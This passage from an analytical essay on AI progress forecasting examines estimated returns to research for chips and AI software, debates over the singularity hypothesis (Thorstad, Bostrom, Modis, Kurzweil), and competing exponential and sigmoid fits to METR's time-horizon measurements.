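Bloom and colleagues estimated b at 3.1 for the US economy, assuming a is 1, so r is about 0.32. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in research effort from 1930 to 2015 at 4.3% a year. Multiplying that by 0.32 gives about 1.4%, close to the actual growth in productivity. If a is three quarters instead, the estimate of b drops to 2.4 but r hardly changes, so the ratio is much easier to estimate than either exponent.

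The value of r is very different for chips, the textbook example of ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was around 5, a very high return to research.

An example with smaller numbers shows that these two facts are compatible. Suppose research effort grows 20% a year for ten years and then stays constant for another ten. The last row assumes that a is 1.

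| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the technology in the first decade | 13.6% | 24.5% |
| Time to double | 5.4 years | 3.2 years |
| Total gain in the first decade | 3.6-fold | 8.9-fold |
| Research productivity after ten years, compared with the start | about one sixth | about one sixth |
| Yearly growth at the end of the second decade | 4.6% | 8.1% |

Research productivity falls by the same amount in both columns, because growth is steady while effort rises sixfold. A large fall in research productivity is therefore weak evidence about r, but it shows that b is positive and that growth will slow once effort stops rising. In both columns, the growth rate drops by nearly two thirds within ten years.

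When r is above 1, the technology improves faster than research effort grows. This matters most if the technology can do the research itself, as AI might, because progress could then speed up even as each new idea became harder to find.

### Estimates of r for software and AI

Most studies of AI define A as efficiency, meaning how little computing power a program needs to reach a given level of performance. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate for AI models and collects others from 2025, including one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

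| Field | Estimate by | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
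| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Chess has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish from 2013 onwards. They converted rating gains into efficiency, counting 100 Elo points as about a doubling, and measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. Fitting the full equation gave them 0.83. Dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of effort (23%) gives 2.4, about three times as much, but this shortcut works only if growth has had time to settle into a steady relation with effort.

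In the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point per field, the average pace of improvement over the whole period. They measured effort by counting the people who had written papers on the subject. For logical formulas, they inferred even the pace of improvement indirectly, by combining another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law. The resulting r of 3.54 is closer to a guess than a measurement.

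With so little data, the choice of method matters a lot. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to Thorstad that Davidson co-wrote, gave r for linear programming as 1.51, but Erdil and colleagues' main estimate, from the same data, was 1.08. When a reader pointed this out in the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a post about the paper, the post's author answered that he had meant to use Erdil and colleagues' shortcut figures because he trusted them more than the complicated model.

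Tadepalli's estimate, the most recent, also uses the shortcut. He pooled four estimates of how fast AI models become more efficient and got about 2.5-fold a year. The most relevant of the four comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth (0.92) by that of staff growth (0.86) gives an r of 1.07. But the efficiency gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, so his range for r is wide. Staff numbers have also grown this fast only since late 2022, so efficiency may not yet reflect the added researchers. In that case the shortcut would underestimate r, whereas it overestimated r for chess.

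Growth in computing power probably biases the estimates in the other direction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from bigger experiments. If computing power counts as part of the effort and grew faster than staff, total effort rose faster than Tadepalli assumed, and r is lower. The paper also notes that most estimates measure the efficiency of training a model, and nobody knows whether returns are similar for the efficiency of running one.

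*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold by 2026, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. The paper lists the information outsiders still lack, above all the pace of algorithmic progress inside the laboratories and how research spending divides between people, data and computing power. The companies could settle some of this by publishing what they know.

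For AI itself, the central estimates all lie between 1 and 2, but only one estimate's range excludes values below 1, and growth in computing power may have inflated that estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes from Erdil and colleagues' work that returns high enough for hyperbolic growth are plausible but unproven.

The evidence that b is positive is stronger. For Stockfish, where the data were good enough to estimate b separately, the estimate was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07. With constant effort, the program's efficiency would therefore rise roughly with the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall every year.

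### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses falling research productivity as part of a broader case against the claim that an intelligence explosion will carry AI far beyond human intelligence, perhaps as far as humans are beyond mice. He is willing to grant that AI may reach roughly human level, and disputes only the assumptions about growth after that.

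He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Extrapolating hyperbolic growth has misled people before. A well-known 1960 model of world population, which had been growing hyperbolically, predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed instead. A defender could answer that acceleration has a precedent, since world output also grew faster and faster over thousands of years. But that acceleration took centuries, and it has not continued in recent decades.

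Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much harder it became to discover drugs, because regulators also became stricter. In agriculture, rich countries increased research spending by over 60% from 1971 to 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad accepts that AI would be better than people at keeping up with a growing body of knowledge, but argues that it could not make easy discoveries less scarce, because the scarcity comes from the problem and not from who is researching it.

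He adds that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If one tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Physical limits can be bottlenecks too. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions. He also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power, so a 33-million-fold increase in transistors did not make computers 33 million times more intelligent.

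Bottlenecks are a good argument against unlimited growth, but they still allow a great deal of growth before reaching a limit. A tenfold speed-up of AI research would fit ten years of progress into one. Researchers can also replace a slow component instead of speeding it up, as the Transformer's inventors did when they replaced recurrence with attention.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

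Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences of the singularity do not overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities may be small, but Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable.

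Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that intelligence differs from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and the first also applies to Plebe and Perconti, who extrapolated in the opposite direction from a few selected successes.

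Nick Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* is more detailed. He writes

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into design, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of further improvement. In one of his examples, effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. Intelligence then doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after 18. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance with Moore's law. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, each further unit of capacity must be getting easier to add.

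But Thorstad points out that research effort rose 18-fold. He concludes that the history of chips, properly read, would not support even exponential growth in intelligence.

Thorstad is right about the history, but his correction changes Bostrom's result less than he suggests. With an r of about 5 for chips, growth would still accelerate if effort rose in proportion to chip density, though less sharply than in Bostrom's example. Thorstad's conclusion also depends on his claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware. Evidence about research productivity can't settle that claim, because it concerns how much intelligence additional computing power produces.

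Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's other examples is stronger. Bostrom suggested, for instance, that an AI might improve quickly by reading the Library of Congress, or that one clever insight might be enough to produce superintelligence. Reading the library could plausibly improve an AI, but Thorstad sees no reason to expect sustained acceleration from it. The suggestion about a single insight mostly restates the conclusion it is meant to support.

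### How long effort can keep growing

Progress has stayed exponential for decades despite falling research productivity, because research effort grew. Chips are the clearest case, but Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields. The essay *Draft for comment* argues that people outside economics have misread their paper, and that ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation. This argument also counts against the slowdown hypothesis, since enough new researchers can make up for harder problems.

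Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. But research effort can compound too, so the result depends on which changes faster. *Rebooting the Singularity* also separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which it describes as much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad's standard of evidence is appropriate for claims about growth over many orders of magnitude, but too demanding for the question of whether progress will speed up over the next few years.

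The reply has its own weakness, because human research effort cannot keep growing at its recent pace. OpenAI's workforce has grown 2.3-fold a year, and a company with 5,000 employees growing at that rate would employ everyone on Earth within 17 years. If research effort eventually grew by only 4.3% a year, as it did in the US economy in the twentieth century, and r were between 1.07 and 1.89, AI efficiency would improve by about 5% to 8% a year in the long run, compared with about 150% recently. Growth would slow gradually without reaching a ceiling, much as in the OECD's "Progress slows" scenario, unless something other than people supplied the research effort.

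Genewein and colleagues think that new ideas are probably getting harder to find in AI research, as they are in general, but that this may slow progress only slightly if AI systems become useful researchers first. They consider it unclear whether the slowdown has already begun.

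## Why technologies follow S-curves, and how one S-curve can succeed another

If new ideas became harder to find, progress would keep slowing gradually without reaching a ceiling, whereas an S-curve has one. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded a forecasting firm, argued that all natural growth eventually reaches a ceiling. His chapter appeared in the same book as Plebe and Perconti's.

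Rabbits in a fenced field multiply in proportion to their number while grass is plentiful, then more slowly as it runs short, so their population follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Modis applies the same reasoning to technology. Buyers of a new product tell others about it, so sales rise exponentially until few potential buyers are left. He concludes that an apparently exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve, still far from its ceiling.

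Modis also tried to estimate how far growth can continue. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it first followed is higher by a factor of 1/(1 - p). At p = 13% the difference is 15%, which he thinks most people would notice. A trend that has just begun to bend therefore has a ceiling about seven times its present level. If no bend is visible, this calculation gives no upper limit. Modis derives one from the further claim that anything with a serious effect on society must already have completed roughly a tenth of its growth. He supports this claim with three cases (American oil, transistors on a chip and world population), which is thin evidence for such a general rule.

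His own curves have a mixed record. One that he fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the actual share followed it until 1995. But in 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before it stopped growing. Poulson, the Intel chip he mentioned, had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, yet by 2022 nearly two thirds of the world was online. New transistor designs and cheap smartphones had renewed the growth that he expected to end.

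### A forecast from 28 milestones

Modis's best-known forecast is about the pace of change in general. He collected 302 turning points in the history of the universe from sources such as the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar". He grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. It follows that

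change = constant / years until the next milestone

If the constant is 1, a milestone scores 0.02 when the next one comes 50 years later and 0.04 when it comes 25 years later.

He then fitted two curves to the scores. On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time and infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2023. This is hyperbolic growth in calendar time, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* lists Kurzweil among the first to arrange such events along a hyperbolic curve. The other curve is bell-shaped, like the slope of an S-curve, and its gaps eventually lengthen again. The exponential curve put the next three milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while the bell curve put the first two of these in 2033 and 2078.

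The exponential forecast failed. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, which grew out of a 2021 talk, noted that the forecast required five milestones by then and that he had seen none. He still expected the next milestone in 2033, and in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* he suggested it might be a cluster of achievements that included AI. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early. He refitted the curve to human history alone and now expects the next milestone in about 2050.

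The latest milestone came ten years early, a large error for a wait that Modis had put at 38 years. The early arrival also weakens his case for a slowdown. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates the last four milestones to 1903, 1949, 1995 and 2023. The gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent gap is the shortest in the series and, by his own formula, marks the fastest change so far. The decline appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve. AI, the 2023 milestone, cannot be scored until the next milestone arrives. If that came in 2035, AI would score 0.083, more than twice the peak of the fitted curve.

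The bend also rests on very few points, because, as Modis notes, a plain exponential fits everything before the Renaissance. He chose the milestones partly by his own judgement, and for the 2025 paper he added 25 suggestions from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. He has also raised the possibility that recent milestones only seem crowded together because people remember recent events better than distant ones. A more basic problem for AI is that his curve treats the whole technology as one event, so even if the curve is exactly right, it doesn't show how fast AI will improve between now and 2050.

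### Ceilings on a method and ceilings on a field

The book printed two short comments after Modis's chapter. One was by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. He thought the critical question was how much computing power and what software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. If Vinge is right, the existence of a ceiling matters less than its height. In AI, the height depends on what sets it:

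| What sets the ceiling | Example | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| A physical limit | The least energy and matter that can process one bit | Nothing, but it may be very far away |
| An exhausted input | Text that people have written | Another source of data, or a method that needs less |
| A bounded test | The share of problems solved, at most 100% | A harder test |
| The end of what one method can do | Making vacuum tubes ever smaller | A different method |

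Only a physical limit applies to a field whatever its researchers do. The other three apply to one input, one test or one method, and a field can outgrow them. American oil production, one of Modis's own examples, outgrew the limit of one method, conventional drilling. As the old wells ran out, yearly production fell by almost half between 1970 and 2008, as one would expect from an S-curve. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and by 2023 production was far above the 1970 record.

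Researchers have tried to measure ceilings of this kind in reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from training. They described the share of correct answers, R, as a function of the computing power used, C:

R = R₀ + (A - R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

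R₀ is the score before training and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time closely predicted the next 50,000.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues made the model's last layer calculate with more precise numbers, their estimate of the ceiling, A, rose from 52% to 61%. Someone who had studied only the first recipe could have mistaken the effect of rounding errors for a limit of reinforcement learning. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Some other changes, such as reducing the time chips sat idle, helped a model reach about the same ceiling with less computing power.

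A fitted ceiling can also come from the choice of formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits its results with this kind of S-curve and with a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Both fit well over the observed range, but only the S-curve has a ceiling.

### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

In the second comment on the chapter, Kurzweil angrily replied that Modis had attacked a claim he never made. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve. He claimed that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, and measures that outlast any one technology keep growing exponentially, above all the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. He wrote that car accidents, AIDS and the number of internet users were irrelevant because none of them measures the power of an information technology.

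His main evidence is a chart that he described in an essay eleven years earlier. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. They represent five technologies:

1. electromechanical calculators, such as those used for the 1890 US census
2. relays, which are electrically operated switches, in wartime code-breaking machines
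3. vacuum tubes, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
4. separate transistors, in machines for the first space launches
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, then switched to transistors, which work differently. Computing speed per dollar grew faster across such changes, doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. In Kurzweil's account, Moore's law describes only the fifth computing technology, and he expected it to end by 2019 without ending the larger trend. He estimated that the physical limits of computation were trillions of times above the 2012 level.

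Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially since then, but it is doubtful that the growth is speeding up. Genewein and colleagues use a growth rate of 1.5-fold per year, which is an average over six decades and means a doubling every 1.7 years. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* disagrees with estimates that doubling takes two to three years and argues that Kurzweil's trend held until 2023. The newest machine on its chart is a graphics card, which does many more simple calculations per dollar than a general-purpose processor. Whether growth is speeding up therefore depends partly on which machines count as comparable.

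Modis thinks that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for example, came in four waves and then ended. In his model, the steps get longer and larger until the middle of the big curve, then shorter and smaller. If successors arrived ever faster, Kurzweil would see a sign of acceleration, while Modis might see a sign of exhaustion. The size of each step distinguishes the two cases, since the later steps in Modis's model bring smaller gains.

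Modis applied this rule to Microsoft's Windows. The versions after Windows XP had lasted only about half as long, so he judged the technology 69% to 80% exhausted and expected it to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

### Three S-curves that add up to an exponential

A small example shows how the succession works and how it can fail. Suppose three methods each follow a logistic curve that at first grows about 65% a year. Their ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, and their inflection points are in years 0, 10 and 20. The last column shows an exponential that grows 26% a year.

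| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | Total | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 67 | 59 |
| 15 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 178 | 190 |
| 20 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 609 | 609 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 1,034 | 1,957 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 1,103 | 6,290 |

The total stays close to the exponential for twenty years, although the first method has stopped improving by year 10 and the second by year 20. There is no fourth method, so the total is about half the trend value in year 25 and less than a fifth of it in year 30.

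A coming plateau is hard to see in the total. A fourth method with a ceiling of 10,000 and an inflection point in year 30 would have kept the growth going. In year 15 it would have contributed only about 5.5, or 3% of the total, so its absence would have been easy to miss. If it came five years late, the total would be about 1,860 in year 30, then climb steeply again to about 6,100 in year 35, the level that the trend predicted for year 30. A late successor therefore produces a temporary plateau that people could easily mistake for a permanent one at the time.

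Each ceiling in the example is also ten times higher than the last. If every method had added the same amount, the total would have risen in a roughly straight line. Tenfold increases are easier to sustain when improvements multiply, as when a better algorithm runs on a faster chip, because each new method then only has to bring the same percentage gain as the one before it.

### Whether a successor arrives in time

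Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on successors that arrive on time and are large enough. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that at least twenty technologies were candidates to take over from Moore's law. He admitted that nobody could necessarily tell which would do so, but thought that one "invariably" proves suitable. His favourite, carbon nanotube circuits, has not replaced silicon.

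His chart cannot show how often successors fail to appear. It plots the machines with the best price for their performance in each period, as a speaker explains in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), so it leaves out technologies that went nowhere. Computing is also a field that people study because it kept growing. Passenger aircraft are a counterexample. Jets succeeded propellers, but speeds then levelled off because Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, was too expensive for airlines to adopt widely. It retired in 2003.

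In AI, a new S-curve has sometimes begun before the previous one flattened and sometimes long afterwards. The Transformer replaced recurrent networks while those were still improving, but more than twenty years passed between the slump in expert systems and the Toronto team's ImageNet win.

The succession argument is almost impossible to refute when it gives no dates. If growth slows, supporters can say that the next technology is late, and if growth continues, they can count almost any design change as a new technology. The claim that every exponential is really an S-curve has the same weakness, because its supporters can always raise their estimate of the ceiling. To their credit, Modis and Kurzweil also made claims that could be proved wrong, such as Modis's date of 2033 and Kurzweil's ever shorter doubling times.

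However, the argument does not depend on a breakthrough every few years. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, and much less through rare inventions like the Transformer. When hundreds of small S-curves overlap, their total stays smooth, and the failure of any one hardly affects it. Overall progress would still slow if most of the small changes refined one underlying design and that design could not be improved much further.

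### From pre-training to reasoning training

The most recent possible succession in AI is the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The timing fits, since OpenAI released o1 two months before the reports of smaller gains from pre-training. But reasoning training starts from a pre-trained model and depends on how good that model is, so it did not replace pre-training the way transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

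In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence with chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained small models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pre-training, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A language model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

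As the total computing budget grew, the best results came from giving a larger share of it to reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million adjustable weights, that share rose from 5% to 32%. This looks like a succession, with returns to pre-training diminishing as reinforcement learning takes over, but when Shen and colleagues gave the larger models 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted any success, reinforcement learning helped little, and more pre-training often helped more. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from making models choose moves they already sometimes found, although on hard puzzles it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent. If large language models behave in the same way, a ceiling on pre-training would also hold back the method meant to succeed it.

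Part of the early progress in reasoning training came from an increase in computing power that cannot continue at the same rate. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much computing power to train its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning as it had used for pre-training. OpenAI increased the computing power it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Starting from DeepSeek's share, tenfold growth per generation would bring reasoning training up to the computing power of pre-training in less than two generations. After that, the computing power used for reasoning training could grow only about as fast as the total computing power that companies can afford.

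## Whether the data can show a bend in advance

If the gains from reasoning training are running out, measurements of AI ability might show signs of it before progress stops. METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time, are useful for checking this because they have no maximum. But when two teams fitted curves to largely the same horizons, one found steady exponential growth and the other found an S-curve already past its midpoint.

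### METR's straight line

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted their straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of 12 frontier models, the most capable of their time. In the latest version of the study, these horizons range from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. METR had first estimated o3's horizon at about 90 minutes. The horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If that pace continued, AI's horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

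METR was more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon, which moves the whole line up without making it steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026) later reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The slope could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis didn't test.

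There were early signs of an upward bend. o3's horizon was clearly above the trend line (p = 0.006), and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Estimates for such short periods vary a lot. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

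In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the data supported a plateau about equally well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, point out that METR had considered an S-curve only briefly, in an appendix, and had put its inflection point far in the future. They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, the last of them OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, which is another name for a logistic S-curve:

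h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and σ rises from 0 to 1. The ceiling is γ, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the timing. The best fit puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but it can be roughly estimated because a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates from that summer: 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the curve passed between these values in June, its ceiling was between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, was already close to it.

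### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the bend. In their second model, the horizon is a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ b(d) (1 + γ₂ r(d))

The base ability b comes from pre-training and all other training except reasoning training. The reasoning ability r is zero for models without reasoning training. Both follow sigmoids, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning training works only on a good base model, which is consistent with the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues.

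In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper came out. Ge and colleagues suggest that base ability levelled off because larger training runs had become too expensive, and that reasoning then kept overall growth going but would soon level off too.

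They support this with a theorem about a product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x - α) × σ(x - 2α) × … × σ(x - kα)

Long before the first inflection point, every factor grows nearly exponentially, and the product grows like e^(kx). Once a factor passes its inflection point, it largely stops contributing to the growth rate. If α is at least 2, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling by the time the last factor passes its inflection point, so it can at most quadruple after that.

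The theorem shows how a few S-curves can produce a long period of fast growth, but it does not match what happened to time horizons. The logarithm of a sigmoid always curves downward, and so does a sum of such logarithms, so the percentage growth rate of a product of sigmoids always falls. METR's horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. The fitted model can reproduce this because the 1 in its brackets lets reasoning ability start from almost nothing and temporarily raise the growth rate. A third ability could do the same. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a plateau is "baked into" their model unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and that the data cannot show whether one will.

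### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between a model's measured horizon and the value on the curve. The errors they report make sense only if the horizons are in minutes, so the square root of each is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
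| Base times reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base times reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base times reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The error in the last row is suspiciously large. That model becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it should do at least as well as METR's curve if fitted the same way. Its error is more than eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons. The table therefore compares fitting methods as well as curves. The single sigmoid had the lowest error, but it was also the only curve fitted to minimise that error.

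METR fits its exponential by minimising squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, not in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts four seconds for a model whose horizon is two seconds, and four hours for a model whose horizon is two hours. In logarithms, the two errors are equal. In squared minutes, the second counts about 13 million times as much as the first. A fit in minutes therefore almost ignores the years when horizons were short and depends on the last few models. From late 2024 to late 2025, their horizons rose in a nearly straight line, which the middle of a sigmoid can fit closely.

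Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits this data better, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with its length. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from about one hour to four and a half hours, so a curve that fits such estimates to within five minutes is fitting noise. But a logarithmic fit gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5, so a recent slowdown has to last for several models before it changes the line much.

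Neither method can do much about the ceiling. For a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling K,

1/h ≈ 1/x + 1/K

where x is the value that the original exponential would have reached by then. Suppose x is 16 hours. If the measured horizon is 13 hours, the ceiling is about 69 hours. If it is 14 hours, the ceiling is 112, and if it is 15, the ceiling is 240. At 16 hours there is no sign of a ceiling at all. An error of an hour or two, which is small for these measurements, can therefore change the answer from a plateau within a year to no plateau. The estimate becomes reliable only when h is well below x, and by then the bend has already happened.

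Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They also say that multiplying the two abilities is an assumption that needs much more testing. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer the plateau as an alternative.

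### The forecast against later models

METR's estimates for new models exceeded the single sigmoid's ceiling of 3 hours 40 minutes almost at once. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model on Ge and colleagues' list, and METR put its horizon at almost five hours. In February 2026, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 and a half hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is well above the ceiling. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

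The two-ability model is harder to judge because its forecast and METR's exponential were similar until about 3 July 2026. But both were too low by then. Starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days gives between five and six hours in March 2026, about a third of METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview. The two-ability model's date for reasoning also implies a rough ceiling. If base ability had nearly finished growing by June 2026, the horizon could at most double from there, to about 15 hours. Mythos Preview had passed that level before the predicted inflection point.

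The tasks changed during this period, which makes the comparison less exact. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. In early 2026 METR replaced them with a set called Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. This lowered the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from nine minutes to four, and lower horizons for early models make the trend steeper. Some of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from the new tasks.

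The new set also had gaps. Tadepalli counts measured human times for only 96 of its 162 tasks longer than a minute. The measurements had also reached a ceiling set by the tasks. When a model solves nearly all of them, its horizon depends on a handful of the longest, which is why METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 98 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's practice of leaving models with horizons above 16 hours out of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR added its last point to the chart, Claude Mythos, in May 2026.

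The post *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the 1.1 set that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Horizons would still grow exponentially, so this is a more modest prediction than a plateau.

### The November 2026 update

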